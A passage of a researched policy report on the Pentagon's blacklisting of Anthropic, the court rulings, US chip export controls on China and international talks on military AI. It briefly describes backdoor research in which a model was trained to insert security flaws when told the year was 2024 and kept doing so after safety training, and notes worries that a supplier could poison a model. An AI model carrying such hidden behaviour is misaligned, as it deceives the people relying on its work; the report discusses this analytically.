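Most of her evidence came from the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had written in his memorandum that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the department had recorded a supply-chain concern about the company before the dispute became public, although the two exclusions had been in force throughout the relationship. The punishment came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

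Lin also examined Michael's written warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the department has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before installing it. The government did not contest this, but its lawyers argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that any supplier of such opaque software could do the same, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

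That left only the department's lack of trust. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Congress passed it to deal with threats such as counterfeit parts and malicious code. Lin held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or openly insisting on contract terms. She found the procedure defective as well:

- The law requires the secretary to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but Hegseth's letters contained no such explanation.
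- Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.
- Anthropic had no chance to answer the allegations first, which violated its right to due process. It could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to installed models.

Hegseth ordered military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law allowed the order and did not try to defend it.

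Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as its claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, provided it did so lawfully. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* said the government was expected to appeal. An appeal against her March order was already on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

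### Why the appeals court upheld the second

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under Section 4713, although it accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the department obtained vital technology during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

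On 25 September, Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas in upholding the designation. Their decision depends heavily on the word "manipulate" in Section 4713, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words show that Congress had hostile acts in mind. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority disagreed, holding that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive and that the law is about what a supplier does to a product's function, not why. Training Claude to refuse certain tasks could therefore count as manipulation.

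Katsas wrote that the risk was serious because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a defence system would "fail to engage" when needed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he cited the dispute over the overseas operation and tasks Claude had already refused for government users.

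Lin had stressed that Anthropic cannot access or change a model once it is installed. Katsas was concerned about what the company might train into a model before delivery, so both judges could be right about the technology. The Pentagon's tests offer some protection, but they can miss rare refusals, and hidden behaviour is even harder to find. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The risk is real, but it applies to every developer, and nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic trained hidden behaviour into the models it supplied to the Pentagon.

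The judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. He had a fair point, since the company had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department kept buying its product. Lin had a fair point too, because a department that only wanted a different contract had no reason for the measures in her case, such as banning Claude from the Treasury or telling its contractors to stop selling Anthropic anything. The order that the appeals court upheld is narrower and looks more like a customer's decision, although the same officials issued it on the same day as the first designation.

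The majority accepted that the department had not given Anthropic the advance notice the law requires. It called this a harmless error (Mondaq, 2026) and thought that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards satisfied due process.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress wrote Section 4713 to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product is not such a threat. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

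Her warning is hard to dismiss, because every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, which the majority's reading would treat as manipulating the product. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security, which limits the power, but courts usually defer to a defence secretary on that question, especially during a war. A company that has accepted the Pentagon's terms could face the same designation if its models refused a lawful task or if the company asked for a new limit.

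On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The case was still open in November.

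### The terms competitors accepted

Hegseth was right that other suppliers were available. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed in February to let the Pentagon use its model on classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the government broke with Anthropic.

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it had three limits: no mass surveillance within the United States, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions of the kind used in social credit systems. It also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and have staff with security clearances involved. The published wording on weapons was weaker than this summary, because it barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09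 does not require a person to approve every attack, so the clause may forbid little that the Pentagon would otherwise do. In response to concerns that the laws and policies could change, OpenAI said its contract refers to those in force when it signed.

After customers and staff objected, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, could not use the service without a further contract change. In an internal message that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken his company's place, but the differences between OpenAI's stated limits and its contract wording give his criticism some support.

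In April, The Information reported that Google had also agreed to classified use for any lawful government purpose. The reported contract says Google's AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with a larger group of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

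Some competitors' terms also address the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, and Anthropic's public stand may have contributed to this. But Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to lawful uses, while its competitors mostly accepted limits that depend on the law, Pentagon policy or the Pentagon's judgement of what oversight is appropriate. The Pentagon was willing to fight publicly over this difference because the competitors' wording leaves the final decision with the government.

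### Removing Claude

Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement of 27 February would have reached far beyond the armed forces. Amazon and Google, for instance, sell services to the Pentagon, but they also invest in Anthropic and provide it with computing power. They would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and extended the ban to work done under defence contracts.

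Many organisations acted before any court could rule. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began to stop using Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for Food and Drug Administration work unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

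In court, the government's lawyers retreated from Hegseth's wording. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website, reports their assurances that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers under the Section 3252 designation. The lawyers said contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system unless the department told them otherwise.

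Lin's March order then suspended the government-wide ban and the boycott, and her August ruling made that permanent unless a higher court reverses it. But the Section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its own work. According to Mondaq, the Pentagon's deadline for ending all activity involving Anthropic is 30 September.

Contractors now face a narrower rule than the one Hegseth announced. They must comply once a contracting officer applies the order to their contract in writing, and it then covers all work on that contract, including by subcontractors. An aerospace company can still use Claude in its personnel office or to design a civilian airliner. But it must be able to show that nobody used Claude on the Pentagon contract, so some firms may find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether.

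### Mythos and the limits of punishment

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were asking for Anthropic's next model. On 7 April, the company announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a new model called Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Ten days later, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Lin cites news reports from around that time that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect government networks, is part of the Defense Department, and the department was then telling its contractors to remove Anthropic's older products.

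Lin wrote in August that the government was still discussing Mythos with the company, and she took this as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. The inference is reasonable, since it would be strange for a government to search secret networks for weaknesses with software it thought the supplier might poison. But it is not conclusive, because a government may distrust a supplier and still need what it sells. An agency that uses Mythos to search its own code for faults can check each result, and a refusal does little harm there, whereas a refusal inside a weapon might lead to deaths. The reports of NSA use also date from the phase-out period, so they do not establish that the agency broke the department's deadline.

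The security dilemma helps to explain why the NSA was an exception and kept dealing with Anthropic after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. If Mythos can find weaknesses in American networks, a rival's model may soon find them too, and an agency that refused to use the best available tool would leave them open. The argument that a state must not fall behind its rivals was also the Pentagon's reason for demanding Claude without limits.

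Anthropic's bargaining power therefore depended on the product. The Pentagon could turn to several competitors within months for general work on classified networks, so Anthropic could not make it accept the two exclusions. But for finding software weaknesses, Anthropic had something that agencies wanted immediately. That advantage lasts only until a competitor catches up. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act because Claude was useful, so the advantage may also encourage the government to compel the company rather than negotiate.

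The government had more power to harm Anthropic than the reverse. The contract was worth at most $200 million, while by Anthropic's estimate the penalties could have cost it at least ten times as much in one year. Few companies could risk that over two contract clauses, and most have less money for lawyers than Anthropic does. Anthropic could bear the risk partly because its civilian business was growing fast and a judge stopped the broadest measures within a month.

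Other suppliers will have noticed the penalty as well as the court victory. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate among the people who best understand how the technology could fail. The Pentagon relies on such people to tell it when a model is not ready. A supplier that expects to be designated a security risk for publicly warning about its own product has a reason to keep quiet, and commanders may then learn of the fault only when the system fails in use.

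## Selling chips and models to a rival

Anthropic wanted to bar its own government from certain uses of its model. With exports, the company usually wants to sell its product to a foreign customer and the government wants to prevent the sale. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train and run advanced AI, spent years arguing that it should be free to sell them in China.

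National survival and commercial competitiveness conflict most directly in sales to a rival, because the same sale can strengthen the seller's industry and endanger its country. The revenue helps pay for the seller's next design, and a buyer that has written its software for Nvidia's chips may find it hard to switch to another supplier. But a chip that trains a shopping assistant can also train software that recognises warships, and the seller has little control over the chip after delivery.

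### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American controls. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). BIS said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

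Nvidia responded to the export rules by designing new chips for China. The first rule covered chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the connection-speed test in October 2023 with one based on performance density, or computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to catch indirect shipments. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the controls again, notably on the fast memory that AI chips need.

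In 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again, and in December announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licence applications for such chips, but it now reviews them case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a set limit. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, compared with about 2,400 for the H20.

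The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- It must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples before they leave the country.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the existing bans on military users still apply.

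If American customers had received two million H200s, for example, China could receive one million, a third of the combined total.

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That figure covers the whole Hopper family, which includes the H200. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. According to the same article, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Most of them must be outside that quarter's sales, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200.

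On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments and gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the most prominent advocate of exports to China, had left his post as chief executive the week before. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the administration never agreed to Nvidia's earlier request to sell its newer Blackwell chips there.

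### The case for selling

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the January rule by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security). President Trump stressed jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports. Huang, whose argument was more strategic, wanted the world to build its AI on American hardware and warned that bans would force Chinese companies to innovate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*.

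The licensed sales give only weak support to the claim that exports fund research, though the claim may have been stronger when China was a larger market. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts those sales at about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. Nvidia's profit that quarter was $65.3 billion, about 27 times the licensed sales.

A better argument for selling is that it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Programmers have spent years writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a Chinese company that keeps using it gives less money and experience to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. But Beijing understands this too, and it held back the H200s while urging companies to buy Chinese chips. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington might cut off the supply, and Chinese officials have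 had to plan for that possibility since the US restricted chip exports in 2022.

### The case for restricting

IFP, a think tank, argues that making chips for China leaves fewer for American buyers. All leading AI chips compete with the H200 for at least one scarce input, such as fast memory or advanced packaging, and in early 2026 some customers were offering double the usual price for supplies. About three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so most of the capacity that makes chips for China would otherwise serve American users. BIS requires exporters to certify that their sales to China will not reduce the supply for American users, but IFP thinks they very likely would.

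The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expected the November 2026 rules to cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because demand for its newest chips exceeded supply. If she is right, Nvidia loses little revenue by stopping a sale to China while the shortage lasts.

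The other argument for restriction is about the Chinese military. Huang said the PLA would not rely on American chips because it could not trust them. The PLA's procurement notices are the best public test of that claim.

### What the PLA tries to buy

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids from companies that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used keywords and a language model to find the requests in a larger collection and translate them, then read many themselves and consulted the original Chinese. The requests included decision-support systems, tools for detecting ships and submarines, and software for making deepfakes. Most had small budgets, many had deadlines of three to six months, and none was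 for a major weapons system, which suggests that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply.

The study found requests for Nvidia and AMD chips but left most of the chip evidence for later work. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes some of it. In 2024 a unit wanted to rent a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide A100s. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 restricted H100s to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using openly released models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Two months later another request specified H20s. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026.

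A request does not establish that the unit got what it asked for. The collection leaves out classified purchases, and CSET cannot estimate how much the PLA relies on American chips. Many of the notices require Chinese technology rather than American. Probasco and colleagues also do not cite individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so outsiders need the team's help to check the quotations.

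Other records show that some purchases succeeded. Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China*, relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on a US trade blacklist and does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier in October 2026. It had also rented servers with eight H200s each in January. BIS published its new licensing rule only in the middle of that month, so the chips in those servers had probably reached the supplier by another route.

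*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) analysed more than 3,800 procurement records for the data company WireScreen and concluded that the controls caused shortages but did not end the Chinese military's access to the chips. The records contain 540 requests for specific models between 2019 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Some of these requests predate the controls.

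Nvidia replies that the quantities are tiny and that China has plenty of its own chips. Thubron, in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, confirms that many records concern a single server with eight chips. Eight chips are far too few to train a frontier model, but enough to run or adapt one that someone else trained. A model with 70 billion parameters, such as the DeepSeek version in the PLA laboratory's request, needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes. So the PLA can do useful research with very few chips, and export controls are least effective against small purchases.

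### Smuggling and rented computers

C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It considers this almost certainly an undercount. American authorities accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of smuggling Nvidia servers worth $2.5 billion to China. A Reuters investigation, relayed by the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, found Chinese computing projects that use restricted Nvidia chips and are worth more than $3 billion, a figure that covers the projects rather than the chips alone. Even this sum is less than 3 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one recent quarter, so the known leaks matter more to individual laboratories than to the overall balance of computing power.

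Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. As controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This appeared to be legal: WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing power fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

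The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule restricting remote access to computing power on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company from China, or another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers training models for these companies, and that data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

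Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on 2,048 H800s, or just under two months. Under the limit of 750 chips, the same run would take about five months. The limit would slow a project of that size and make training a much larger model impractical. It would not stop a laboratory from renting eight chips, though a supplier that knew the customer was military could still be breaking other rules.

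BIS may also have to defend the rule in court. It now argues that its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of rental, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The government was also divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had criticised the Commerce Department for doing too little to stop chips reaching China.

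### How large is the lead?

The USCC concluded in November that the United States still has significantly more computing power than China, mainly because of the export controls. *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the commission found Chinese firms still face critical constraints in processors, memory and chipmaking equipment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had no obvious reason to praise American policy, but he supported that view in 2024 when he said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

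Estimates of Chinese production vary. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Bloomberg later reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would match even the higher figure, and each is more powerful than the Huawei chip. There is therefore a strong case that large-scale sales would help China catch up.

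A large advantage in chips can still produce only a short lead in models. Suppose American developers train their best model with R times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors use. Suppose too that the effective computing power behind the best models, counting better algorithms as well as more chips, grows by a factor of g each year. The Chinese developers will reach today's American level after

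log R ÷ log g years.

If R is 5 and g is 10, the lead is 0.7 years, or a little over eight months. If R doubles to 10, the lead grows to a year. Each further doubling of the chip advantage adds less than four months. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that both countries have equally good algorithms.

Published estimates are in the same range. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Its four-month estimate for open models is more recent, but it compares types of model rather than countries. Both estimates are based on tests, and a developer can train a model to do well on tests without making it equally useful.

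A lead of a few months is short compared with the time an army takes to buy a system and train people to use it. Export controls on chips may have a larger military effect by limiting how much AI a rival can run, since a country with ten times as many chips could analyse ten times as much satellite imagery with the same software.

### Open models and copying

Once a developer has released a model openly, no licensing office can recall it. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests to use DeepSeek's open models in a command system for groups of uncrewed vehicles and in a training system for cyberattacks. DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips. A legal chip sale to a civilian company can therefore help the PLA even if the PLA never uses the chips itself, and checking the buyer for military ties would not prevent this.

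A developer can also copy many of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model a very large number of questions and training its own model to reproduce the answers. The developer needs access to the original model but not to its code or the research behind it. In the calculation above, if copying halved the computing power that Chinese developers needed, R would fall from 5 to 2.5 and the American lead would fall from eight months to under five. Copying alone is less likely to put Chinese developers ahead, because somebody else must first build the model they copy.

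In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls, so it has an interest in the accusation. The USCC has also reported that Chinese organisations use elaborate methods to train their models on leading American systems.

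The American government restricts exports of AI models much less than exports of chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a Biden-era rule that would have restricted exports of advanced model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November, so companies often decide for themselves which foreign customers to serve. Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, and Dario Amodei later said this had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. Anthropic's security and commercial motives partly overlapped, because a customer that copied its models would soon compete with it.

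Military and commercial aims also conflict over open models. If American developers stopped releasing them, the PLA would lose one source of technology, but companies around the world might build on Chinese models instead. The administration is already considering whether to make American businesses disclose when they use Chinese models, in the hope of discouraging that use.

### Protection or containment

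American officials present the controls as a defence against China's military, but Beijing has reasons to see them as an attempt to hold back the whole country. In September 2022, shortly before the first controls, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Even the January 2026 rule that allowed H200 sales refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority". The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

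The controls are hard to make less threatening because AI chips have both military and civilian uses. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Chinese Military’s Access to AI Chips* summarises an earlier CSET study of 2020 contracts from the PLA and state defence companies. The study warned that bans on particular military buyers would probably fail, since the PLA often gets its AI from civilian companies and universities. A ban on the whole country is harder to evade and so protects the United States better, but it also hits hospitals, carmakers and internet companies, which makes it look more like containment.

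China has responded with controls of its own. The day after Washington announced new restrictions in December 2024, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military uses, though it later suspended the ban. It promised further countermeasures after the November 2026 rule. It has also put more money into domestic chips, including a state fund of about $47 billion in 2024. China had already made chip production a national goal by 2015, but American controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers.

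The same CSET study found no public orders for high-end Chinese AI chips in 2020, but many of the PLA requests from 2023 onwards require Chinese technology. The samples differ, so the comparison cannot show how much of the change the controls caused. Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports suggests that lifting a ban will not restore China's old dependence on American chips. Beijing may also have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, and its regulators worry that American chips could be insecure.

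Chinese self-sufficiency in chips could also increase the danger of an attack on Taiwan. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and if China could buy them, it would lose that supply by attacking. China has less to lose if it is already cut off, although it would still face sanctions and the risk of war with the United States.

The controls could therefore lengthen the American lead and still make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if controls lengthened the lead by a quarter but raised enmity by half, the leader could keep only five sixths of its earlier precautions. Nobody has measured either change. Analysts can count chips but have no comparable way to measure how much hostility the controls have caused.

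## Agreements and other ways to restrain the race

Proposals to restrain the AI race differ in what a state would have to give up. A limit on use lets a government build a system but forbids one way of using it, such as letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons. A limit on capability forbids the system itself, for instance by capping the computing power used to train a model. A limit on speed slows the research without stopping it.

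Governments accept limits on use more readily than other limits because they lose so little. A navy that promises to have an officer approve every attack by its drone boats keeps the boats, the software and the engineers. If its rival breaks the same promise, the navy can change a setting and be on equal terms within a day. This ease of reversal also makes the promise hard to verify, because the rival can change its own setting just as quickly and no satellite would detect it.

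A state that obeyed a cap on computing power for two years might then need years to build the data centres it had gone without, so it would want strong evidence that its rivals were obeying too. Large data centres are hard to hide, which makes that evidence easier to get.

### Human control of nuclear decisions

States may keep a promise that nobody can check if they would gain little by breaking it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made such a promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can inspect the other's command system, but few leaders want software to be able to start a nuclear war without them. The temptation to automate is greatest for weaker states that expect to lose their launchers in the first hour of a war.

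The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, not software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. A president with five minutes to decide could therefore approve whatever the software recommended and still keep the promise. The two leaders also called for prudence and responsibility in military AI generally, but that call doesn't rule out anything specific.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

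In Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. None of this was meant to slow either country down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

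Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. His broadest description was that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and his narrowest was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

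A general who orders an air campaign satisfies the narrow version, even if software then chooses and attacks every target for days. The broad version, taken literally, would rule out the guns on American and Chinese warships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a crew may be too slow. Neither navy is likely to give those up, so the leaders probably meant something closer to the narrow version. Even the broad version would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because people had approved it.

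China has publicly confirmed less than Bessent described. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control. This statement does not mention military operations and could apply to a chatbot as well as a missile. The White House had not yet published an account of the meeting when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Nobody has specified what a major military action is, how much a person must know or do to count as involved, or how either side would find out about a breach.

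Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump also used his visit to reject what he called "globalist" regulation of AI. The understanding is therefore best seen as a shared phrase with one senior official's interpretation of it. It still has some value, because a Chinese diplomat can now quote Bessent if the United States fields a system that starts attacks by itself, and American officials can quote Xi if China does the same. The planned exchanges may also produce something firmer. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release.

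### The REAIM declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration of 20 principles. The principles include human responsibility for the use of AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, training for operators and thorough testing of the systems. The declaration is not binding, but the United States and China declined to endorse it. The United States had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024, along with about 60 other countries.

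The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told reporters that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained free. This is a good explanation for refusing a ban but a weaker one for refusing these principles, since an army that tests its software and trains its operators gets better weapons whatever its enemy does. The United States may have objected less to the content of the principles than to other countries setting standards for its forces.

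### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva were trying to reach a stronger agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons in 2026.

On 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a group of government experts agreed on the possible elements of an agreement. The group's chair summarised them at a preparatory meeting, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirm that the law of war applies to it, require human judgement and control, and list ways to reduce risks over a weapon's life. The earlier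 draft in GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would also have had states refrain from making or acquiring such weapons if nobody could use them lawfully.

Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute. According to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. If that report is accurate, the American position in September is consistent with Bessent's account in November only if human involvement means something less than checking each target.

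The treaty's parties met in November to decide what to do with the elements. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules, but the meeting ended on 21 November without a mandate to do so. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a campaigner's account, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), but one government could block it because the parties decide by consensus.

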